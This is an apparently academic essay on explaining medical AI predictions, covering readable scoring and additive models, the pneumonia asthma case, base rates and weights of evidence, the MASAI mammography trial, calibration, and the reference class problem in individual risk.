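| Log odds | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last row shows the risk as log odds. Anyone can check that each point adds 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and that a person with no points has log odds of −1.

It is harder to choose the points. RiskSLIM looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimize

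$$\text{average penalty on the training cases}+\lambda\times\text{number of items used}$$

where the penalty is the same logarithmic one that classifiers generally use, and λ is the loss of fit that the developer will accept to have one item fewer. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a score himself by adding items, dropping items and rounding before he turned to the program.

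An *additive model* replaces the points with curves. For a yes-or-no outcome, it has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_k(x_k)$$

where each f is a curve for one input that a person can look at. A straight line for age would have to raise the risk by the same amount every year. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, knows of no healthcare model for which that would be appropriate. A curve can be flat up to 50 and then climb. The developer can also add a term for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer, and draw it as a colored grid.

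### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models began with a decision not to use the most accurate model. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model in which each variable's curve is a straight line.

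One team had also trained a system that produced readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

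Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the project chose logistic regression for use on patients. The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, for example by removing the asthma input and retraining, but they worried because they couldn't see what else the network had learned. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home too.

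Caruana and colleagues returned to the data of 14,199 patients with a readable additive model that included ten pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.849 for boosted trees, a strong black-box method, and the 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again learned the asthma pattern, but this time an expert could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

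Other curves looked suspicious too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also received care earlier. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) adds heart disease to the list and warns that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human or policy effects. He also notes that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict patients' outcomes under current care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

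Blood urea nitrogen, a blood test for kidney function, is even closer to the process variables described earlier. Its value was coded as 0 if nobody had measured it or staff assumed it was normal, and the curve showed a lower risk for those patients. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. Heart rate was coded as 0 in 91% of patients for the same reason. A clinician can see the drop at zero on a plotted curve and ask what it means.

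This is strong evidence that readable models help experts find faults, though success depends on what the expert knows. Everyone noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors know. If treatment had halved the apparent effect of some other disease, the model would still have shown that disease raising the risk, and probably nobody would have objected. Deleting a term may also leave part of the pattern in related inputs, such as chronic lung disease. A modern attribution method might well have shown asthma lowering the risk in the neural network too, one patient at a time. The additive model's advantage is that the asthma term is the same for every patient, apart from any pairwise terms that include asthma, so an expert has to find and repair it only once.

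### Showing the base rate apart from the evidence

A clinician can read every term of an additive model and still not find the base rate. Developers usually shift each curve to average zero over the training patients, so the constant β₀ differs from the base rate in the same way as a SHAP base value does. For the 1,000 patients described earlier, the constant would be −1.62. The developer could instead set it to −1.39, the base rate in log-odds, and use weights of evidence for the finding (+2.30) and its absence (−0.64) without changing any prediction.

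In 1984, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones described a clinical system that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Spiegelhalter recommended weights of evidence for explaining algorithms in a 2018 lecture. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) then required explanations to present base rates separately from the relevance of the inputs. They tried this on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cells, sorted into ten groups. For one case, a single bar chart showed that the model predicted cancer, with the base rate and the size of the cells counting slightly against it and their concavity and compactness counting very strongly for it.

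As with fever and chills, the weight of each further finding has to come from patients who already have the earlier ones. For findings e₁ to eₙ in a patient from group c, the chain rule of probability gives

$$\log\frac{P(e_1,\dots,e_n\mid D,c)}{P(e_1,\dots,e_n\mid \text{not }D,c)}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(e_i\mid e_1,\dots,e_{i-1},D,c)}{P(e_i\mid e_1,\dots,e_{i-1},\text{not }D,c)}$$

For the two patients at 71%, the display would look like this:

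| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds before the findings | −1.39 (20%) | −3.89 (2%) |
| First finding | +2.30 | +2.30 |
| Second finding | none | +2.51 |
| Total weight of evidence | +2.30 | +4.81 |
| Log odds after the findings | +0.92 (71%) | +0.92 (71%) |

A clinician who sees −1.39 in the first row knows that the program has already used the 20% rate, so she has no reason to correct for it.

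That depends on the c in the formula. The standard algorithm starts from the overall rate in the data and treats every input as evidence, including age or ancestry. If 5% of all patients had the disease, A's display would start at −2.94 and list +1.56 for the group and +2.30 for the finding. The total of +3.86 would look like evidence about the patient, though about 40% of it came from the group. The developer can prevent this by putting group membership first and adding it to the prior. Someone has to decide which inputs count as the group, and there may not be one right answer.

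### The algorithm and its ten users

A doctor usually has to choose among many diagnoses. The evidence for flu against everything else is not very informative, since "everything else" includes broken legs. The algorithm that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues published in 2021 therefore rules out alternatives in stages:

1. Divide the remaining diagnoses into a set that contains the predicted one and a set that does not, for example viral and bacterial diseases.
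2. Calculate the prior log odds of the first set against the second.
3. Calculate the weight of each finding, or each group of related findings, given those already counted, and add the weights up.
4. Show the prior, the separate weights and the total, then discard the second set and start again.

The process stops when only the predicted diagnosis remains. If no natural grouping exists, the software looks for a set that the evidence strongly favors and that contains about half of the remaining diagnoses. At that rate, 1,000 diagnoses would take about ten rounds.

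For some models, this display shows the model's own calculation. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, stores how probable each finding is with and without the disease. Because a neural network doesn't store these probabilities, the software has to fit a second model to the network's predictions and calculate the weights from that. The display is then another post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objections to such explanations apply to it.

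Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested how well such a second model recovers the true weights. The estimates improved with more data and got worse as the number of inputs grew. But both the original and the second model were naive Bayes classifiers, so they did not test what happens when the second model's assumptions are wrong.

They also interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners as they used the display. Each worked through a tutorial of about 40 minutes, then answered questions about a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories, such as lifestyle and business. Seven of the ten struggled to understand and use the prior probabilities. On average, participants spent a third of the tutorial on them, and most ended up ignoring them or using them incorrectly.

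The participants could still use the display to answer questions for which the priors mattered. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that participants may have picked up information about the priors indirectly, for example from the class probabilities on the screen. Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative input value. Seven accurately explained, stage by stage, why the model had ruled out other categories.

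A test with ten people and a set of news articles cannot establish how clinicians would perform. Doctors know more about disease rates than data scientists know about the share of lifestyle articles, but doctors also commonly neglect base rates. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that clinicians will use the base rate once it has its own row.

Labels could make matters worse. The tutorial called a weight from 1.15 to 2.3 "substantial", one from 2.3 to 4.61 "strong" and anything higher "decisive". Patient A's finding is on the line between substantial and strong. Patient B's evidence is "decisive", yet 29% of patients like B don't have the disease. The word correctly describes the evidence, but a hurried reader will probably apply it to the diagnosis.

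### Correlated findings and long lists

Findings in real patients overlap, and a display that ignores this can be badly wrong. Suppose B's second finding has a likelihood ratio of 20 on its own, but only 12.25 among patients who already have the first finding, because the two tend to occur together. A naive Bayes classifier would multiply the first finding's ratio of 10 by 20 and give B a probability of 80% instead of 71%.

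The chain rule gives the right total, but it requires estimating how findings occur together, which takes far more data than estimating each one separately. The weights also depend on the order in which the software counts the findings. If it counts B's second finding first, that finding gets +3.00 and the other +1.81, where before they had +2.51 and +2.30. The total stays at +4.81. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that logistic regression has a similar limit. Subtracting the prior log odds from its output gives the total weight of evidence, but dividing that total among the findings requires a further assumption, such as independence.

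If three findings usually occur together, the software can reasonably treat them as one group with one weight, as it did with the cell measurements. The clinician loses some detail, but the number she sees no longer depends on an arbitrary order within the group.

Length is a more practical problem. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and Caruana and colleagues call models with fewer than 100 small. They would show the terms in a scrollable list, sorted by importance, with links to background information. They report that a second model, which predicts hospital readmission, stayed intelligible with thousands of inputs and matched boosted trees (both had an AUROC of 0.78). But it seems unlikely that any clinician would read thousands of curves. A small team could read them before the hospital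 starts using the model, and the clinician would see only the terms that matter most for her patient.

Leaving out the small terms is risky, though. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that would display only weights beyond plus or minus 2. Ten hidden weights of +0.3 each add up to +3, which multiplies the odds by 20. An extra line showing the sum of the omitted weights would avoid this problem. A better solution is a model with fewer terms, if one performs as well. On the loan data, Rudin and colleagues found an additive model with 11 inputs that reached 72.3% accuracy, matching the neural network.

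*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends logistic regression, rules and simple decision trees as the first choice in high-stakes settings, but not for highly nonlinear data or complex interactions. Additive models, which combine a curve for each input with a few pairwise interactions, partly address this limitation. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) describes them as a way to model nonlinear relationships while keeping much of the transparency. However, they cannot fully capture a risk that depends on five inputs in combination.

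### How far the approach reaches with images

Rudin herself expects less of directly readable models on images. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would be useless, because the same pixel shows lung in one patient and rib in the next. In her 2025 paper, Rudin applies the argument from many good models only to noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For problems without that noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, she writes that very complex neural networks dominate, and her theory gives no reason to expect a simple model to match them. Medical imaging probably includes both kinds of problem. Whether a film shows a fracture is often a matter of fact, while whether a small nodule will turn out to be cancer may be partly unpredictable from the film.

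Her 2018 paper describes a network designed to be partly readable. During training, it picks out small pieces of training images as *prototypes*, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, it looks for areas that resemble its prototypes, scores each resemblance, and adds up the weighted scores for each species. The user sees each matching area beside its prototype. The network classifies the photograph using these same comparisons. Networks built this way were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. But the network learns its own measure of resemblance. A radiologist could see that it had matched a shadow to an earlier patient's tumor without knowing whether it was comparing the outline, the density or the way the scanner renders both.

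*Concept-based models* use medical vocabulary instead. A neural network first estimates findings that a radiologist would name, such as an irregular margin or a calcified spot, and a readable formula then combines them into a diagnosis. This fits the weight-of-evidence display well, because the formula could start from Patient A's 20% and add a weight for each finding. A radiologist who disagreed about the margin could correct that finding and see the probability change. The approach needs training images on which experts have labeled the findings, and it can miss signs that have no name.

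The first step also remains a black box. If irregular margins are more common in older patients, the network may raise its estimate for "irregular margin" when the rest of the scan suggests an older patient. The display would then show part of the group's disease rate as a clinical finding, under a name the radiologist trusts. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) argues for interpretable design throughout medicine and lists prototypes among its promising directions, but it still describes balancing interpretability and accuracy on images as a challenge.

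## The case for testing the system instead of explaining it

A hospital that buys software to read mammograms probably won't find a product whose calculations its radiologists can follow. But it can measure how many cancers the software helps them find and how many healthy women they call back for more tests. Some ethicists think good results are enough. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. On this view, a clinician may use the output of a black box if the system has met the usual standards of safety and reliability for drugs and devices. On the rival Explanation View, even then the clinician also needs a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced the output.

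### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations, however, have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. It took a series of clinical trials to show that this was false.

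A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, names A. J. London as the figurehead of those who apply this lesson to AI. London puts accuracy ahead of explainability and argues that only this approach is consistent with evidence-based medicine. Floridi, the figurehead of the opposing side, wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics. The review covers 34 publications and finds no consensus and no trend over time.

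Defenders of testing can also argue that the asthma rule from the pneumonia project predicted correctly for patients who received the usual care, and that the danger lay in using it to decide whom to send home, a use nobody had tested. This is a fair point, but the researchers discovered the danger by reading the rule, whereas in a trial they might have discovered it by sending people with asthma home.

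*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that post-hoc explanations can make matters worse, because the stated reasons may not be what drove the prediction. The clinician then gets "ersatz understanding", a false impression that she knows how the system works, and may become overconfident. Babic and colleagues want regulators to examine how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to put more emphasis on clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. A physician who prescribes an approved drug may know nothing about the trial behind it, and relies instead on the regulator and other experts. They think she could rely on medical AI in the same way.

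They make an exception for decisions about scarce resources. If software used predictions of kidney damage to allocate a few dialysis machines, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because the procedure has to be fair. They also suggest letting users change the inputs to see how the output changes. A clinician who moved Patient A into the 2% group would see the output fall from 71% to 17%. This is effectively a counterfactual explanation, so even these critics support a method that can distinguish Patient A from Patient B.

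Holm reports a similar position from Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who wrote in 2021 of the "false hope" of current explainable AI. They think post-hoc explanations are useful for developing fair and reliable systems but warn against using them to justify relying on a single output. They would rather developers validate a system in as many different populations as possible, and show that patients do better and that marginalized groups don't bear a disproportionate share of the harm.

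### Diagnoses doctors cannot fully explain

The 2025 review compares unexplained AI output with two kinds of diagnosis that doctors already give. These are *idiopathic* disease, which has no known cause, and *diagnosis by exclusion*, which a doctor reaches by ruling out the alternatives. Patients consent to treatment based on both, and the review found no published objections to this. It also cites estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and that about half the recommendations in clinical guidelines are based on expert opinion alone.

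The comparison shows that consent does not require a known cause, but it works less well for the clinician's own reasoning. A neurologist who diagnoses idiopathic hydrocephalus cannot say what caused it, but she can say which symptoms and scans led her to the diagnosis. For a diagnosis by exclusion, she can list what she ruled out and how. Similarly, a psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but he knows why this patient is getting it. A figure of 71% on its own does not give the clinician that kind of reason.

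Holm's main objection to relying on validation alone concerns shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. If she asks why this is better than the alternatives, her doctor can only reply that the system is usually right. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some other decisions. His objection is therefore more serious for software that recommends treatment than for software that helps a radiologist decide whether a mammogram needs a second look.

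The review replies that a clinician with other evidence can use it to explain her decision, and that without such evidence she couldn't assess an explanation anyway. The second claim seems too strong, because she could still use a correct explanation to learn that A's score depends on the group, and then check whether A belongs to it.

The review also argues that requiring explainability can never improve the best achievable accuracy, since it only narrows the choice of algorithms. That is true, but the requirement may not lower it either, as it apparently didn't on Rudin's loan data.

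### The MASAI trial

A strong example of such testing is MASAI, a randomized trial within the Swedish breast screening program. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or to the European standard, in which two radiologists read every examination. The AI system, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each examination in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

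The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported it after the follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
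| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial also set out to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result met that standard but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from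 breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble.

This is much better evidence of usefulness than any explanation of a single mammogram could be. But the output tested in MASAI included an explanation of sorts. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists were instructed to display the marks after their first reading. The marks showed where to look but not why. The trial does not establish how the radiologists would have done without them.

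The decisions also relied on radiologists' judgment. Radiologists had instructions to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. The low rate of false alarms depended on radiologists who were willing to disagree with the system.

The risk score was also meant to tell radiologists how common cancer was among examinations with similar scores, so that they would be slower to suspect it in the low-risk group and quicker in the high-risk group. In effect, the score gave the radiologist a new prior. But the software had calculated it from the same image she was about to read, so she might count a shadow twice, once in the prior and again as her own finding. The trial does not show how often this happened, though false alarms hardly increased overall.

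Testing the clinician and the software together matters because accurate software does not automatically make the clinician using it more accurate. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A trial also tests one version of the software, so a hospital that later upgrades will be using a system the trial didn't test, though probably a better one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compared version 1.7 of a mammography system with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers (44.5% compared with 45.0%).

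### Calibration

MASAI took place in one country, with one company's mammography machines. The developer had set the software to put about a tenth of examinations in each of the ten score groups, but only 7.2% of the Swedish examinations received the top score of 10, which evidently selected a smaller share of women there than in the developer's data.

Such a score only ranks examinations. If the software reports a probability, the hospital also has to check its calibration. It can sort past predictions into bands, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and compare the average prediction in each band with the share of patients who turned out to have the disease. If 40% of the patients in the 70–80% band had it, the software's probabilities in that band are too high.

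A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. The AUROC, the usual measure in validation studies, depends only on the ranking. If every patient's log odds were too high by 2.5, the AUROC would be the same. A developer could therefore report an excellent AUROC from a new hospital where nearly all the probabilities were far too high.

### Correcting for a different base rate

This is what happens to a classifier that moves to a place where the disease is rarer. Its score contains the prior odds of the training data, so the correction takes them out and puts the local ones in:

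$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{local prior odds}}{\text{training prior odds}}$$

Suppose a model comes from a hospital where 20% of patients had the disease, and a clinic where 2% have it now uses it. The model reports 71% for a patient, which is odds of 2.5. The training prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the local ones are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, so

$$2.5\times\frac{0.0204}{0.25}=0.204\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{0.204}{1.204}\approx 17\%$$

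On the log odds scale, the correction subtracts 2.51 from every patient's score. The clinic can apply it without knowing how the model works internally, but the developer has to disclose the base rate of the training data, and the clinic has to know the base rate among its own patients.

The correction assumes that the clinic differs from the hospital only in the proportion of its patients who have the disease. The finding must still appear in half of the patients with the disease and 5% of those without it, as it did in the training data. The first rate may be lower if the clinic sees the disease earlier, and the second may be higher if patients without the disease have other conditions that look similar.

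| At the clinic (2% have the disease) | Likelihood ratio | Corrected output | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding as common as in training | 10 | 17% | 17% |
| Finding in 20% of the sick instead of 50% | 4 | 17% | 8% |
| Finding in 10% of the healthy instead of 5% | 5 | 17% | 9% |

The output is the same in every row, so the clinic cannot tell from it which row applies. In the second row, the average prediction across all the clinic's patients would not reveal the error either. It would be 1.9%, almost exactly the true rate, because predictions would be too high for patients with the finding and slightly too low for everyone else. To find the error, the clinic would have to look separately at patients with high scores. Of 10,000 patients, 530 would have the finding, and the corrected model would predict 90 cases of the disease among them when there were only 40. With 1,000 patients,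 it would predict 9 cases when there were 4, a difference that could easily be chance.

The assumption can also fail when the model takes the patient's group as an input and the disease is rarer at the clinic only because a smaller share of its patients come from the high-risk group. Suppose half the patients at the training hospital came from the 20% group and half from the 2% group, for an overall rate of 11%. At the clinic, only a tenth come from the 20% group, so the overall rate is 3.8%. Patient A's 71% is still right, because the model has already used A's group. But the formula would multiply A's odds by 0.32 and report 44%. The clinic would be counting the group twice, much like the clinician who raised A's figure to 97%, except that here the error makes the figure too low.

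So before using the formula, someone has to know why the disease is rarer. If the reason is something the model already takes into account, the score may need no correction. This is hard to judge with a scan, because a network may have picked up age or sex from the image.

The formula also cannot repair a system that ranks patients badly. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already used in hospitals that reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on external validation. Subtracting a constant from every patient's log odds would have left that figure unchanged. Each hospital needs outcomes from its own patients and has to check them again as the disease, equipment and software change.

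### Whether this patient is one of the exceptions

Even a system with good local results may be wrong about a particular kind of patient. Suppose that 71% of the patients who score 71% have the disease. One in ten of these patients could still belong to a subgroup in which the rate is 40%, if the rate among the rest is about 74%. A clinician treating someone from that subgroup would be using a number that is well calibrated overall but too high for her patient. This is the most serious objection to relying on tests alone, because clinicians treat one patient at a time.

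Developers can respond by testing subgroups separately. In MASAI, the advantage held for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reports a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI support and 60% without. But AI-supported reading found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40). The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23, so the true effect could be anything from a large loss to a modest gain in detection.

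Smaller subgroups have too few cancers for a reliable comparison. Among the trial's 113 women with a moderate hereditary risk of breast cancer, screening found no cancers with or without AI support. Among 2,173 women with a history of breast cancer, it found ten cancers with AI support and eight without. The researchers could not compare ethnic groups because Swedish clinics do not routinely record ethnicity. Each patient also belongs to many subgroups at once. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations, so even a trial of this size would have an average of about 100 women and fewer than one screen-detected cancer per combination.

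An *uncertainty estimate* is meant to show how far to trust a single prediction. A developer might train the same network several times on different samples of the data and show the range of its answers for each patient. Equally accurate models can disagree widely about the same person. A prediction that ranges from 65% to 76% looks safer to act on than one that ranges from 20% to 95%. The range does help identify patients unlike most of those in the training data, but networks trained on the same records can also share a mistake. If they all learned that asthma protects against pneumonia, they would agree closely on a wrong answer.

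Another method lists enough possible diagnoses to include the right one for, say, 90% of patients. This guarantee is also an average, so the developer could truthfully advertise 90% even if the lists included the right diagnosis for 95% of men and 85% of women.

The system could also *abstain*, leaving a case to a clinician when its uncertainty is high. Suppose it makes 100 errors in 1,000 patients. If it declines the 200 least certain cases, and 60 of the errors were among them, its accuracy on the remaining 800 rises from 90% to 95%. That would make patients safer if clinicians handle the 200 well. But these cases are probably hard for clinicians too, and many may come from groups that were scarce in the training data. A developer who reports the 95% should also report how many patients the system declined and which groups they came from.

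Together, these measures help a lot with exceptions that somebody anticipated, if the test included enough such patients. They help much less with a patient who is unusual in a way nobody thought to record. The system is also still wrong about 40 of the 800 patients for whom it gave an answer, and nothing on the screen distinguishes those patients from the rest. An explanation could expose some of these errors, as the asthma rule did, if it correctly showed what the model had used and the clinician knew enough to object.

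## Whether a prediction can be about one patient

Test results describe patients in general, but a clinician wants a number about her own patient. The part of a diagnostic probability that comes from the patient's findings seems to be about that patient. But researchers learned what those findings mean from statistics on other people, so "population statistics" and "patient-specific features" may not differ in kind.

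### Every patient belongs to many groups

Patient A belongs to a group in which 20% have the disease, but also to other groups, such as people of the same age, people in the same town, and smokers of that age in that town. The disease rate differs from group to group, and the data don't determine which group is the right one for A. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Narrowing the group doesn't solve it, because a group that fits only A has no other patients to estimate a rate from.

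Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. The risk that a model estimates for a patient is the probability of disease among people with the same values for the model's inputs. If a developer adds or drops an input, that group changes, and so does the risk.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem of choosing a group also arises for people who don't define probabilities as frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that a doctor who treats her 71% as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts should constrain it. Those facts will include disease rates in some group. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical methods can reduce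 the problem for a hospital or anyone else making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for one individual.

The choice of group can determine whether a fact about the patient raises or lowers the predicted risk. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated a population in which older people had more kidney disease. When they trained a model only on hospitalized patients, older age lowered the predicted risk, because a young person in the hospital was fairly likely to be there for kidney disease, while an older person might be there for many other reasons.

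Likelihood ratios, such as the ratio of 10 for A's finding, also come from rates in groups of other people, and someone chose those groups.

### Why the split is not unique

Write O for odds, D for the disease, c for group membership and e for the findings. If the calculation starts from the overall disease rate and treats the group as evidence, the chain rule that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use gives

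$$\log O(D\mid c,e)=\log O(D)+\log\frac{P(c\mid D)}{P(c\mid \text{not }D)}+\log\frac{P(e\mid c,D)}{P(e\mid c,\text{not }D)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the first two terms on the right add up to log O(D | c), the log odds of the disease within the group. Substituting this gives

$$\log O(D\mid c,e)=\log O(D\mid c)+\log\frac{P(e\mid c,D)}{P(e\mid c,\text{not }D)}$$

Group membership is evidence in the first equation and part of the prior in the second, but the total is the same.

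This proof also holds if c is a shadow on a scan rather than a group in the ordinary sense. Suppose that 5% of all patients have the disease, and that A's finding is equally common among the sick in every group, and likewise among the healthy. Then there are four ways to divide A's score.

| Patients who supply the prior | Prior log odds | Weight of what remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | −2.94 (5%) | +3.86 (group and finding) | +0.92 |
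| Patients in A's group | −1.39 (20%) | +2.30 (finding) | +0.92 |
| Patients with A's finding | −0.64 (34%) | +1.56 (group) | +0.92 |
| Patients in A's group with A's finding | +0.92 (71%) | 0 | +0.92 |

In the last row, the whole 71% is a base rate, which is how Barreñada and colleagues define a patient's risk. In the first row, A's age or ancestry is evidence, just as the scan is. For a model with k inputs, there are 2ᵏ ways to divide them into base rate and evidence. The data cannot show that one division is better than another, because all of them give the same prediction.

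So nobody can calculate how much of the 71% is "about the patient" without first deciding which inputs count as population, and the arithmetic can't justify that decision. Still, a convention for classifying the inputs is enough to keep a clinician from counting the group's statistics twice.

### How the reference patients change an explanation

Shapley attribution involves a similar choice, that of the reference patient. The top row below uses the earlier reference patient, from the 2% group, and the other rows use different ones. All the reference patients have uninformative findings.

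| Reference patients | Base value | A's group | A's finding | B's group | B's findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2% group | −3.89 | +2.51 | +2.30 | 0 | +4.81 |
| Half from each group | −2.64 | +1.25 | +2.30 | −1.25 | +4.81 |
| From the 20% group | −1.39 | 0 | +2.30 | −2.51 | +4.81 |

In every row, the base value and contributions for each patient add up to 0.92, apart from rounding. The model and both patients are the same throughout, yet A's group accounts for more than half of the rise from the base value in the top row and none of it in the bottom row.

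The zero is correct if the clinician wants to know why A's risk is higher than that of other people in A's group, but it is dangerous if she wants to know whether the program has already taken the group into account. She could easily read "group: 0" to mean that it hasn't, multiply A's odds by 12.25, and get 97% again. She could catch the mistake from the base value of −1.39, but only if the software displays it and she knows where it came from.

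Developers often take their reference patients from the training data. Carriero and colleagues used a random sample of 5,000 of their simulated hospital patients. They regard the resulting explanations as describing patterns in the development population. A hospital with a different patient population would therefore be comparing its patients with those in the development data.

### Evidence that would differ without the disease

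Still, few clinicians will accept that a tumor's shadow on a scan and a date of birth differ only by convention. The best arguments for their view come from philosophers who asked why courts distrust statistics.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a driver whom an unidentified taxi forces off the road, in a town where Red Cab operated six of every ten cabs that night. Most people are uncomfortable making Red Cab pay on that basis, even though it is more likely than not to be responsible. They would be less reluctant if a witness said that the cab looked red. Thomson suspects they are uncomfortable because the evidence lacks a suitable causal connection to the fact in question. The evidence can be an effect of the fact, a cause of it, or the result of a common cause. The witness's report would have such a connection because a red cab would cause the witness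 to see a red cab, whereas the number of red cabs in town does not explain why a red one caused this accident.

Such *individualized evidence* need not be strong, and it can be statistical. In Thomson's example, the racial composition of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both this difference and the rejection of a particular applicant.

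In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) compare two cases with the same probability. In one, a witness who is about 70% reliable identifies a bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns about 70% of the buses in the area. They explain the difference between the cases by *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have identified it as a Blue Bus, but the market share would have been the same.

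The medical equivalent compares Patient A with a Patient C, whom nobody has examined but who belongs to a group in which 71% have the disease. If A were healthy, the finding would probably be absent, because only 5% of healthy patients have it, and the model's estimate would be about 12%. If C were healthy, the estimate would still be 71%. The 5% is itself a statistic about a group, so the reference class problem remains. Enoch and colleagues set that problem aside, noting that it also arises for the witness's reliability.

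A and C also differ if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. A's doctor would want to know what caused the finding, perhaps an old scar or a fault in the scanner. C's doctor would have nothing to look for, since 29% of that group are healthy. Some philosophers think this need for an explanation is the more basic difference. They say that evidence gives *normic support* to a conclusion if a mistake would call for an explanation. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl use the idea to examine prediction software, and argue that even a DNA match from a database search can sometimes qualify as individualized evidence. Michael Pardo prefers a related condition called safety. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their own condition against it in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. Each of these conditions seems to separate a tumor's shadow from a patient's age, but other medical facts are harder to classify.

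| Input | Causal connection (Thomson) | Would it probably differ without the disease? |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor's shadow on a scan | Effect | Yes |
| Raised troponin in a heart attack | Effect | Yes |
| High cholesterol in coronary disease | Cause | No |
| Father's early heart attack | Common cause, such as shared genes | No |
| Inherited BRCA1 variant in breast cancer | Cause | No |
| Age | Arguably a cause | No |

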